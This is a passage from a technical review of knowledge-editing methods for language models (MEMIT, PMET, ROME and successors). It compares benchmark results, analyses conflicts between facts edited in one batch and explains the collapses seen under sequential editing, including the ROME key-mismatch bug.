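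| Layer | Fraction of the remaining gap (PMET) | Share of the original gap (PMET) | Gap left (PMET) | Share of the original gap (MEMIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.265 | 0.327 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.577 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.707 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.167 |

PMET's first two layers do about two thirds of the work, compared with one third in MEMIT.

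The table's assumption is harder to meet for PMET, because its target is the feed-forward output of layer 8. An edit to layer 3 adds to the hidden state, which affects that output only by changing the input to layer 8. If the lower edits didn't affect the output, the gap would never shrink, and the six residuals would add up to 3.6 times $\delta^m$ with the square root and 2.45 times with even division. The real behaviour probably lies between this case and the table's, but in both cases the square root makes the edits to the lower layers larger than even division does.

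### Ten thousand facts

Li and colleagues repeated the MEMIT paper's test with 10,000 CounterFact facts and took the MEMIT scores from that paper.

| 10,000 CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 | 620.0 | 86.2 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 82.0 |
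| GPT-NeoX, PMET | 98.4 | 89.4 | 70.3 | 598.1 | 84.3 |

On GPT-J, generalisation rose by 4.2 points (about 840 more of the 20,000 paraphrase tests passed) and specificity fell by 2.3 points (about 2,300 more of the 100,000 neighbourhood tests failed). The combined score barely changed. PMET's advantage was larger on GPT-NeoX, although fluency fell by eight points. With 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J, the two methods scored within a point of each other on every measure.

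PMET also used a smaller $\lambda$ than MEMIT, 6,000 instead of 15,000 for CounterFact on GPT-J and 15,000 instead of 20,000 on GPT-NeoX. A smaller $\lambda$ strengthens edits but reduces specificity, so some of the difference in the table may come from this setting rather than from PMET's two changes.

### Where the extra recall comes from

Li and colleagues also tested variants of PMET on GPT-J, with the other settings unchanged. One divides the residual evenly, as MEMIT does. Another searches only for a feed-forward adjustment, and a third also writes the attention adjustment into the attention weights.

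| Variant | Generalisation, 1,000 facts | 5,623 facts | 10,000 facts | Specificity, 1,000 facts | 5,623 facts | 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 96.1 | 94.5 | 92.8 | 80.1 | 74.2 | 71.4 |
| Even division | 86.7 | 82.2 | 78.4 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| No attention adjustment | 96.6 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 79.1 | 72.0 | 71.6 |
| Attention weights edited too | 96.8 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 68.6 |

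The square root has by far the largest effect. At 10,000 facts, replacing it with even division cut generalisation from 92.8 to 78.4 and raised specificity from 71.4 to 77.3. Between 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the gap in generalisation grew from 9.4 to 14.4 points and the gap in specificity from 2.1 to 5.9. The square root therefore gained about 4.5 points of generalisation for each point of specificity lost at 1,000 facts, but only 2.4 at 10,000. Even division also produced much smaller weight changes, so the extra recall seems to come from writing the facts more strongly, which does more harm when the weights already hold thousands of them.

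With even division, PMET did worse than MEMIT at 10,000 facts on efficacy (96.7 against 98.9) and generalisation (78.4 against 88.6), despite its smaller $\lambda$. One would expect this if PMET writes only part of the adjustment it finds. Using the square root instead more than makes up for the loss.

The attention adjustment had a smaller and less consistent effect. Leaving it out lowered generalisation by 3.8 points at 10,000 facts. For the two smaller sets of facts, leaving it out raised generalisation slightly and lowered specificity by one or two points. Also editing the attention weights raised generalisation by 0.7 to 1.5 points but lowered specificity by up to 3.4. This result supports leaving those weights unchanged better than the comparison of hidden states does. But Liu, Wang and colleagues raised efficacy in other models by moving part of MEMIT's change into attention, so whether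 to edit attention may depend on the model and on how much of the change is made there.

### Reruns that disagree

In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) got far worse results from PMET. They used it to write 100 facts about 100 different people into a model in one batch, all in the form "Paul Morand's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama".

| 100 facts, distinct subjects | MEMIT efficacy | PMET efficacy | MEMIT specificity | PMET specificity |
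|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

PMET seems to have failed in two ways. On GPT-J, its near-perfect specificity suggests that the edits barely changed the model. On the Qwen models, PMET disturbed unrelated facts more than MEMIT did and still wrote only half of the new facts.

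One suspect is the code. Dong and colleagues ran both methods with EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit that collects many editors. But Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, used the same toolkit with its default settings, and PMET worked well on GPT-J. They wrote batches of 1,000 CounterFact facts and averaged three runs. These are their scores when the new answer had to be the model's top choice:

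| 1,000 facts, greedy-output match | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 21.7 | 3.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.0 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 98.0 | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 91.7 | 70.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 94.3 | 68.3 | 76.3 |

These results also count against strict scoring as the main explanation, since PMET reached 98% on GPT-J under a strict rule. On GPT-2 XL, PMET scored lower than MEMIT under both scoring rules, though the size of the gap differed. Under probability comparison, PMET's efficacy was 57.0, compared with 92.7 for MEMIT.

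Unsuitable settings are a more plausible cause of PMET's failure on GPT-2 XL. Baghel and colleagues placed each method's target states directly into the model, before changing any weights, and measured the perplexity of the new answers. It averaged 1.04 with MEMIT's targets, where 1 would mean certainty, and about 12,600 with PMET's. A few very bad cases can dominate such an average, but PMET's search had clearly failed to find states that produce some of the new answers. Its limits on the size of each adjustment may be too tight for this model. When the researchers repeated the search and update ten times on the same facts, PMET's efficacy reached 99.3, while specificity fell from 91.7 to 75.3.

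Settings unsuited to a new model can't explain the score of 0.25 on GPT-J, however, because Li and colleagues developed PMET on that model. The difficulty of writing long answers into the model also seems an unlikely cause. Dong and colleagues' answers are often several words long, but so are many zsRE answers, on which PMET's original efficacy was 96.9. A difference in settings or toolkit version seems the most likely cause, though the published results don't confirm this.

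Other reruns fall between these extremes. Huang and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact requests in sequence, each with related facts. On GPT-J and Qwen2.5-1.5B, PMET and MEMIT were within a point of each other on efficacy. PMET had slightly higher specificity and slightly lower generalisation, the reverse of the original trade-off. Its efficacy on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 88.4, so it can work on that model, although Dong and colleagues had measured 0.51. On Llama-3, PMET scored 71.8 and MEMIT 62.6. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports very poor results for both methods on Llama-2-13B. PMET succeeded on 13.7% of single edits and MEMIT on 32.6%, and these rates fell to 4.8% and zero in sequential editing.

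### Spreading the change, or editing two layers

Xiaopeng Li, first author of the PMET paper, was also first author of *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025). That paper introduced BLUE, which edits only the first and last layers instead of spreading the residual across layers. It also reruns PMET and tests BLUE on both PMET and MEMIT, with 10,000 CounterFact facts in one batch. The combined scores below are calculated from its results.

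| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 93.5 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | PMET | 97.0 | 86.2 | 77.7 | 86.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.3 | 93.8 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | PMET with BLUE | 93.6 | 81.5 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.7 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| GPT-J | PMET | 99.6 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 86.1 |
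| GPT-J | MEMIT with BLUE | 99.6 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 84.0 |
| GPT-J | PMET with BLUE | 97.7 | 87.2 | 73.3 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 79.6 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | PMET | 81.1 | 70.5 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT with BLUE | 87.5 | 78.1 | 65.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | PMET with BLUE | 67.1 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 64.0 |

In a rerun, PMET again had better generalisation and worse specificity than MEMIT on all three models. On zsRE, though, it scored lower than MEMIT on every measure. Its efficacy on GPT-J was 89.2, compared with 95.9 for MEMIT. The PMET paper reported 96.9, which the rerun did not reproduce even though the two studies share an author.

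BLUE made MEMIT's edits stronger but increased the damage to neighbouring facts, and it had both opposite effects on PMET. The researchers suggest that the square root already preserves more of the residual than dividing it evenly does, so BLUE has less to recover. They also suspect that two layers can't fully make up for the attention adjustment that PMET doesn't write.

Changing the spreading rule therefore mostly involves the same trade-off between recall and specificity. On Llama-3, however, MEMIT with BLUE did better than PMET on all three scores. On GPT-J, BLUE improved generalisation but reduced specificity so much that plain PMET had the best combined score.

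The paper's theoretical case against spreading is weaker than these measurements. The paper derives an upper limit on the difference between the weight change that MEMIT makes in a layer and an "exact" one. This limit rises with the layer's distance from the last edited layer, partly because a loose step in the proof replaces the factor $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$ with $L-l$, which turns 5/6 into 5 for the lowest of six layers. The proof also defines the exact change as one that would write the whole fact in that layer alone, whereas MEMIT spreads the fact over several layers. The researchers note that a rising upper limit doesn't prove that the error rises.

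The BLUE experiments do suggest that dividing the edit evenly across layers hurts results more as batches grow. In Llama-3, BLUE's advantage in efficacy and generalisation generally widened between batches of 500 and 10,000 facts, much as the square root's advantage did in PMET's ablation.

BLUE's most striking gains came from the test with successive batches. But the researchers ran only the BLUE version of MEMIT in that test and copied plain MEMIT's scores from the AlphaEdit paper, so differences in code may account for some of the gain. The PMET results in the same test probably contain a copying error, because on Llama-3 with CounterFact, the scores for PMET with BLUE are identical to those for MEMIT with BLUE on all five measures.

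A separate test of layer pairs in Llama-3 supports the choice of the first and last layers, 4 and 8, which worked best for all four editors tried. On the larger Llama-2-13B, BLUE barely changed MEMIT's scores on CounterFact. Efficacy went from 79.2 to 79.6 and generalisation stayed at about 66.

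## Checking which facts can share a batch

If two facts in a batch need different outputs for the same key, changing how the edit is spread over the layers can't resolve the conflict. This conflict rarely arises in tests on CounterFact, which averages only 1.1 records per subject. A real list of updates may well include five new facts about one person or company.

### How one fact interferes with another

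Suppose two facts in the two-weight example share the key (1, 1), but one requires an output of 1 and the other −1. MEMIT's formula multiplies each residual by its key and adds the results. Here (1, 1) and (−1, −1) sum to zero, so the update is zero and MEMIT writes neither fact. No update could store both exactly, because a matrix gives only one output for each key.

The table keeps the targets at 1 and −1 and changes the second key.

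| Keys of the two facts | Weights that fit exactly | MEMIT's weights | MEMIT's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | none | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 0.9) | (−19, 20) | (−0.014, 0.045) | 0.031 and 0.026 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.667) | 0.667 and −0.667 |

In the second row, an exact fit needs such large weights that the output for the existing key (2, 0) goes from 0 to −38. MEMIT avoids this damage by writing almost nothing, and its second output has the wrong sign. In the third row, the weights (0, 1) satisfy both facts, and MEMIT makes two thirds of the required change.

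Close keys are harmless when the facts need similar values. MEMIT's output for each edited key is a weighted sum of all the residuals in the batch. For the first fact in the second row, its own residual has a weight of 0.378 and the other fact's has a weight of 0.347. With targets of 1 and −1, the output is only 0.031. If both targets were 1, it would be 0.725, more than the 0.556 MEMIT produces when it edits the first fact alone.

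*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) traces interference between two facts to $k_i^TC_0^{-1}k_j$, suitably normalised. This is the dot product of the two keys after whitening, a rescaling that spreads the model's existing keys equally in every direction. If it is zero, neither fact affects the other. The ordinary dot product can be misleading. For the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) it is zero, but the whitened dot product is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the two facts do affect each other. In this case the effect happens to help because their targets are opposite.

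### Many facts about one subject

Dong and colleagues made a second version of their 100 facts about 100 different people, the set on which PMET scored so low. They kept the relations and answers but changed every subject to John Smith. On this version, MEMIT's efficacy dropped sharply with only two facts in the batch and fell below 50% with ten. The table gives the efficacy for all 100 facts, along with results for their proposed fix, MEMIT-Merge.

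| 100 facts in one batch | MEMIT, 100 subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 54% |

Fine-tuning, which doesn't use keys, had nearly the same efficacy on both sets, with differences of at most 0.06, so the facts about John Smith were not inherently harder to learn.

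Dong and colleagues also varied the distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When every prompt began with "John Smith's", the keys were identical. When the relation came first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", the words before the name differed, and the average distance between keys rose to about 10. With different subjects, it was about 26. Efficacy was higher in the groups with larger distances. There were only three groups, but the first two contain the same facts about the same person, so the difference between them must come from the wording.

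MEMIT's failure did not show up in its specificity scores, which were 0.98 to 1.00 with one subject and 0.82 to 0.93 with 100 subjects. Dong and colleagues attribute the high scores to failed edits hardly changing the model, which leaves unrelated answers the same. The zero update in the toy example would also have perfect specificity. But MEMIT-Merge scored just as high while writing far more of the facts. A second reason is probably that all these edits share one key, so the update has rank one in each layer and disturbs few other subjects. The specificity test did not include other facts about John Smith, where damage is most likely.

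Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a larger dataset for this problem, S²RKE, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each. On GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, they found that ROME, MEMIT and PMET all performed markedly worse when the edits shared a subject. For MEMIT and PMET, this happened both in batches and in sequence. In a pilot test on GPT-J, they kept the total number of edits constant and made one, two or three edits per subject. More edits per subject lowered efficacy and generalisation but hardly changed specificity or perplexity, so the usual tests for damage did not detect the problem here either.

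### Giving each subject one value

For three facts about Michael Jordan, MEMIT finds three separate vectors and asks the matrix to return all of them for one key. MEMIT-Merge instead searches for a single vector $v$ that makes the model give every new answer about the subject:

$$\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v[\,o_j \mid s, r_j\,]$$

Here $s$ is the subject, and each $r_j$ is a relation with the new answer $o_j$. One vector can encode several facts because the later layers combine it with the rest of the prompt. An unedited model already works this way, since Jordan's sport and birthplace share a key. The toy example is more restrictive than a real model because its value is a single number, which can't be both 1 and −1.

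With 100 facts about one subject, MEMIT-Merge recovered between a third and just over half of the lost efficacy. The success rates above 90% in the paper's abstract don't apply to batches of this size. Generalisation stayed low, at 0.32 to 0.44, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 for 100 facts about different subjects. Few users will need to change 100 facts about one person, and the method did much better in small batches.

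In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) reported a more practical weakness. Models edited with MEMIT-Merge recalled new facts in the declarative form used for the edit but often failed on questions and instructions. They traced this to the merged values, using Qwen2.5-7B and 200 samples from S²RKE. To see how precise a value had to be, they added random noise until the model's accuracy fell below a threshold, such as 90%. Values for isolated facts tolerated noise with an average length of 92.9, but merged values tolerated only 23.3. Rewording the prompt shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the merged values could tolerate.

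Liu and colleagues propose RoSE, which averages the search over several ways of asking and replaces $C_0$ in MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix. The second change reduced the shift to 17.4. They argue that $C_0$ is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are already nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 (0 means at right angles and 1 means pointing the same way). But a few pairs can still be very similar when the average is that low, and those are the pairs that need protection.

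### Similar keys for different subjects

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for passages whose whitened keys in Llama-2 resembled those of CounterFact subjects. The closest unrelated match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one that ended in "The Toyota Celica". Two subjects can therefore have keys similar enough to collide without sharing a word, but these are the worst cases from a very large search, so they don't show how often such pairs occur in a batch.

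Two names for the same thing can also have quite different keys. When Yan and colleagues rephrased a subject, for instance from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the normalised similarity generally fell from 1 to below 0.4. After single edits to Llama-2, ROME's success rate was 100% with the original name and about 61% with a rephrased one. Adding each important alias to the batch as a separate request may therefore be worthwhile.

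Shared words before the subject can also make keys similar. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *EAMET* that MEMIT's efficacy in Llama-2-7B was close to zero on one CounterFact relation, twin cities. Prompts for this relation usually begin "The twin city of" or "What is the twin city of", and the key at the end of the city's name depends partly on those words. The subjects were all different, so a search for repeated names would not have revealed the problem.

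Long passages pose a similar problem when an editor writes them piece by piece. *AnyEdit++* (2026) found that successive pieces of fixed length often had very similar keys in Llama-3.1-8B, so a later piece could overwrite an earlier one. Splitting the text where the next words were hard to predict made the keys more distinct.

### Matching the values to the keys

EAMET, Dai and colleagues' own editor, keeps the keys fixed and fits the residuals to them. It first computes the cosine similarity between every pair of keys, then adds two penalties to the search for each fact's residual. The first penalises differences between the overall distribution of similarities among the residuals and that among the keys. The second penalises differences in the individual similarities for the 50 closest keys. Facts with similar keys should then get similar residuals, as in the toy case where both targets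 were 1. EAMET uses the same weight update as MEMIT.

Dai and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into a model at once and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. On CounterFact, they also put short random texts before the prompts.

| Efficacy, 10,000 facts | CounterFact, MEMIT | CounterFact, EAMET | zsRE, MEMIT | zsRE, EAMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.0 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 |
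| Llama-2-13B | 48.0 | 92.9 | 69.2 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 62.1 | 89.7 | 57.1 | 87.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 89.2 | 92.4 | 82.9 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.8 | 93.9 | 78.4 | 85.7 |

On CounterFact, EAMET made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. On zsRE, where many facts share a subject, it raised efficacy by 37 points on Qwen2.5 and 7 points on Llama-3. For zsRE subjects with several facts, EAMET's success rate stayed fairly stable as the number of facts per subject grew, while the other methods' rates fell.

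The large gains on Llama-2-7B may come partly from the choice of layers. EAMET edits only layers 3 and 4. When Dai and colleagues used it to edit layers 4 to 8 instead, its CounterFact efficacy fell from 89.1 to 77.6 and its generalisation from 61.2 to 36.8. Keys are more alike in this model's higher layers, and their average similarity at layer 8 is nearly twice that at layer 4.

The evidence that mismatched keys and residuals cause failures is mixed. Dai and colleagues scored the mismatch for each of 200 facts. With a five-token text before the prompt, MEMIT's accuracy in Llama-2-7B was 94% for the ten best-matched facts and 46% for the ten worst. But from 200 to 1,000 facts, the mismatch grew about as much in DeepSeek as in Llama-2, yet accuracy fell by less than two points in DeepSeek and by nearly 12 in Llama-2. The paper's theorem doesn't resolve the question, because its upper bound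 on the error is loose even when the keys don't interfere at all.

Average key similarity is also a poor predictor of which models will have trouble. It was 0.02 in Qwen, 0.03 in DeepSeek, 0.05 in Llama-2-7B and 0.19 in Falcon. The first three rank in the order of their MEMIT scores on CounterFact, but Falcon has the highest similarity yet scored 89.2. The paper's text describes Falcon's keys as well separated, which contradicts its own figure. Checking for individual pairs of facts with very similar keys is better than relying on the average.

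### Mixed topics and difficult relations

Facts on different topics can share a batch. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write up to 700 facts into GPT-J, drawn equally from two CounterFact relations. They tested four pairs of relations. One combined people's citizenship with countries' official languages, which have different types of subjects and answers. Another combined people's citizenship with the places where they work, which have similar types of both. For all four pairs, the mixed batch scored close to the average of the two relations edited separately, so sorting a batch by topic seems unnecessary. However, CounterFact rarely repeats a subject, so the test doesn't cover changing one person's citizenship and workplace together.

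The relation itself matters more. Meng and colleagues edited 300 facts from each of 27 relations and found that every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, so the Michael Jordan request is one of the harder ones. MEMIT showed a trade-off between generalisation and specificity on this relation and on the one linking a product to the company that owns it. One reason could be that athletes have similar keys, as Yan and colleagues found for Jordan and Kobe Bryant, but neither study tested this explanation. Scoring each relation separately is useful because an overall score can hide a relation that fails almost completely, as twin cities did.

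### Requests that contradict each other

Meng and colleagues removed conflicting requests before their scaling tests, but a real list of updates may still contain some. Merging the values doesn't resolve these conflicts. If one request makes Jordan a baseball player and another makes him a footballer, the best result the merged search can reach is a probability of one half for each answer.

Such conflicts can easily arise when several people send edit requests to one model. *CollabEdit* (2024) handles this situation by keeping one of the conflicting requests according to a fixed rule, such as first come, first served. *OneEdit* (2024) keeps a separate database of facts and, before each edit, searches it for an entry with the same subject and relation but a different answer. If the conflicting entry came from an earlier edit, *OneEdit* can undo that edit before making the new one.

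Some contradictions involve two different subjects. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of editing a model to say that Marie's husband is Jacques, then that Jacques's wife is Maurice. The second edit should cancel the first. They made such pairs of edits one after the other in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME and MEMIT, the second edit changed the probability of the first statement by less than 2%, so both remained in the model. The two edits have different keys, Marie's and Jacques's, so they would probably not cancel in a batch either.

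Other tests used pairs of edits that conflict because of a third fact. For example, one edit changed the language of *Hamlet* to French, and the next changed Shakespeare's language to German. These edits also weakened the model's recall of the fact connecting them, that *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's. With ROME, the probability of such connecting facts fell by 70% in GPT-2 XL and 81% in GPT-J. This is probably another effect of shared keys, since the edit to Shakespeare's language also changes the value used to recall his works.

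### Checks before writing a batch

These problems call for three checks. The first two need only the list of requests, and the third needs the model.

1. To find contradictions, convert all names to a standard form and group the requests by subject and relation. If a group has more than one answer, keep one by a fixed rule, such as the most recent. For relations that have a reverse, such as husband and wife, also generate the reversed statement and compare it with the rest of the list.
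2. Count the facts for each subject. Where there are several, use one merged value, as in MEMIT-Merge, or an editor such as EAMET, and test the result with ordinary questions as well as the original prompts. Writing the facts in separate updates is not a reliable way round the problem, because Duan and colleagues found that later edits to a subject damage earlier ones.
3. Compute the keys in the layers to be edited and compare every pair, preferably after whitening. For 10,000 facts, computing the keys took Dai and colleagues 18 minutes, less than 2% of the time for the whole edit, and comparing them took a fraction of a second. Where two keys are very close but the answers differ, possible remedies are to edit a lower layer, to use EAMET, or to reword the prompts so that the subject comes first. The last of these is untested. None of these studies gives a threshold for keys that are too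 similar, so the best course is to start with the closest pairs and try them in a small batch.

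## Adding facts one at a time: forgetting and collapse

A batch edit needs all its facts at once. Facts that arrive over months can be added by editing the model again each time a new one comes in, but each new edit can change the answers that earlier edits introduced, even when no two facts share a subject.

In the two-weight example, ROME writes the first fact, with key (1, 1) and target 1, by setting the weights to (0.2, 0.8). Suppose a second fact has key (1, −1) and target −1. The edited matrix already returns −0.6 for this key, so the residual is −0.4. ROME's formula adds (−0.08, 0.32) to the weights, which makes the second answer exact but changes the first answer from 1 to 1.24.

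| | Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Preservation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| After the second edit | (0.12, 1.12) | 1.24 | −1 | 1.31 |
| Joint solution | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |

The joint solution gets both facts right and disturbs the existing keys less. ROME doesn't reach this solution because its second update leaves out the first fact's key. Running the first edit again would return the first output to 1, but it would also move the second from −1 to −0.856.

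### Gradual, then abrupt

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how such errors add up in real models. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject edited twice, and wrote each sample into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. They tested ROME, MEND and constrained fine-tuning this way, and tested MEMIT on longer series of edits.

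After each edit, they compared probabilities to check whether the new fact had been written into the model. About every ten edits, they also counted how many earlier edits the model had forgotten and ran it on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks, each with 200 examples, were judging the sentiment of a review, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one statement follows from another, and spotting ungrammatical sentences.

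With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but specificity and scores on the four tasks slowly fell, and the share of forgotten edits slowly rose. Since all the subjects were different, the edits must have been changing the outputs for other subjects' keys.

Then a single edit caused an abrupt collapse. The model forgot almost all its earlier edits, new edits began to fail, and the scores on all four tasks dropped to zero. Given a prompt about the network that aired *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, the collapsed GPT-J wrote "CBS" dozens of times. The collapse came after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another.

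Of the two baselines, constrained fine-tuning caused no abrupt collapse, but the model never retained more than a handful of its earlier edits. With MEND, the model lost earlier edits almost at once, and its task scores fell to zero within 100 edits.

MEMIT, also writing one fact per update, made more edits than ROME before its abrupt phase began: about 1,400 in GPT-J and about 4,000 in GPT-2 XL. It forgot roughly a third as many facts as ROME, though fewer of its new edits succeeded. GPT-J kept its task scores until it collapsed, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before collapsing.

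Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli also measured how far the edited layer had moved from its original weights. With ROME, the distance jumped when the model collapsed. They then wrote each fact responsible for a jump into an unedited model by itself. These edits, which they called disabling edits, still disabled the model, and on average they moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did.

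When they repeated this test with MEMIT, the fact edited just before the collapse did not damage a fresh model in the same way. MEMIT's collapse therefore depended on earlier edits, whereas ROME's could come from a single fact. They suggested that MEMIT was more robust because it edits several layers, but other researchers soon found a more specific cause of ROME's collapse in its code.

### How often one edit is enough

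Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched systematically for disabling edits. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and measured its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences, counting a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. On CounterFact, ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. It caused none on zsRE.

The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. The table shows what this did to three ordinary tasks.

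| GPT-J, accuracy | Before | After one edit | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 75.4% | 51.9% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 49.5% | 26.2% | 25% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 61.4% | 0% | 0% |

Editing had this effect on GPT-J for fewer than 0.4% of CounterFact's facts, so an average over thousands of single edits hides these cases. The usual specificity test can miss them too. After one edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL passed the specificity test perfectly but had a perplexity above 6,000.

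These counts also help explain why ROME's collapse came so unpredictably in the longer series. If someone edits CounterFact facts into GPT-J in random order, the first of the 85 harmful ones comes after about 255 edits on average, compared with about 280 for GPT-2 XL. Both averages are within the range of 100 to 1,000 edits in which Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli observed collapse.

Yang and colleagues wrote all 107 harmful facts one after another, then did the same with 107 ordinary facts. In Llama-2, writing the harmful facts with ROME raised perplexity from 37.3 to over 100 billion, while writing the ordinary ones raised it only to 37.5.

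No single MEMIT edit caused a collapse, but the harmful series raised Llama-2's perplexity to about 68,000, and even the ordinary series raised it to 100. GPT-2 XL did not collapse under the harmful series, mainly because MEMIT successfully wrote only 23 of the 107 facts.

### The fault in ROME's code

Two groups independently traced the disabling edits to a mismatch between ROME's published formula and its code. One was Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and the other was Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The formula uses one key throughout, the average over several random prefixes. The code used this averaged key, $\bar{k}$, in some places and the plain key, $k_p$, from the prompt without a prefix, in others:

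$$\Delta_{code} = (v - W_0k_p)\,\frac{\bar{k}^T C_0^{-1}}{\bar{k}^T C_0^{-1} k_p}$$

Multiplying this update by $k_p$ still gives exactly the residual, so the edit succeeds on the plain prompt and passes the efficacy test. But the weight change can be enormous, because the denominator can be close to zero when the two keys differ. With a single key, the denominator compares that key with itself and is always positive.

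In the toy example, let the averaged key be (1, 1) and the plain key (1, −0.24), with a target of 1. The denominator is then 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. The table shows the code's update and two consistent alternatives.

| Keys in the formula | Weights | Plain prompt | Averaged key | Existing key (2, 0) | Existing key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the original code | (25, 100) | 1 | 125 | 50 | 100 |
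| Averaged throughout (R-ROME) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.008 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain throughout (P-ROME) | (0.813, −0.780) | 1 | 0.033 | 1.63 | −0.78 |

The mixed keys write the fact but distort the outputs for both existing keys, which should be 0. The same pattern appears in real edits to GPT-2 XL, where the denominator averaged 0.04 for harmful edits and 9.6 for ordinary ones, while the other part of the update differed only by a factor of about two.

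The two keys differ this much mainly when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as in the edit to China that damaged GPT-2 XL. The first token has no text before it, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key looks quite unlike the keys of later tokens. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the harmful prompts, the keys became normal.

Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral avoid this problem because they add a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed too. The 21 harmful facts in Llama-2 instead have subjects that end in a full stop, like "Clint Murchison, Jr.", a pattern nobody has explained.

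Using the averaged key throughout stopped the collapses in all three models. The highest perplexity that any harmful fact caused in GPT-2 XL fell from about 26,000 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But the corrected method often failed to write these facts, with an efficacy of 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2.

The R-ROME row of the toy table shows why. The edit stores the new value under the averaged key, but the plain prompt produces a different key. When the researchers put one of the random prefixes before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and 91% in Llama-2. This confirms the diagnosis, but it doesn't help much when a user starts a question with the bare name.

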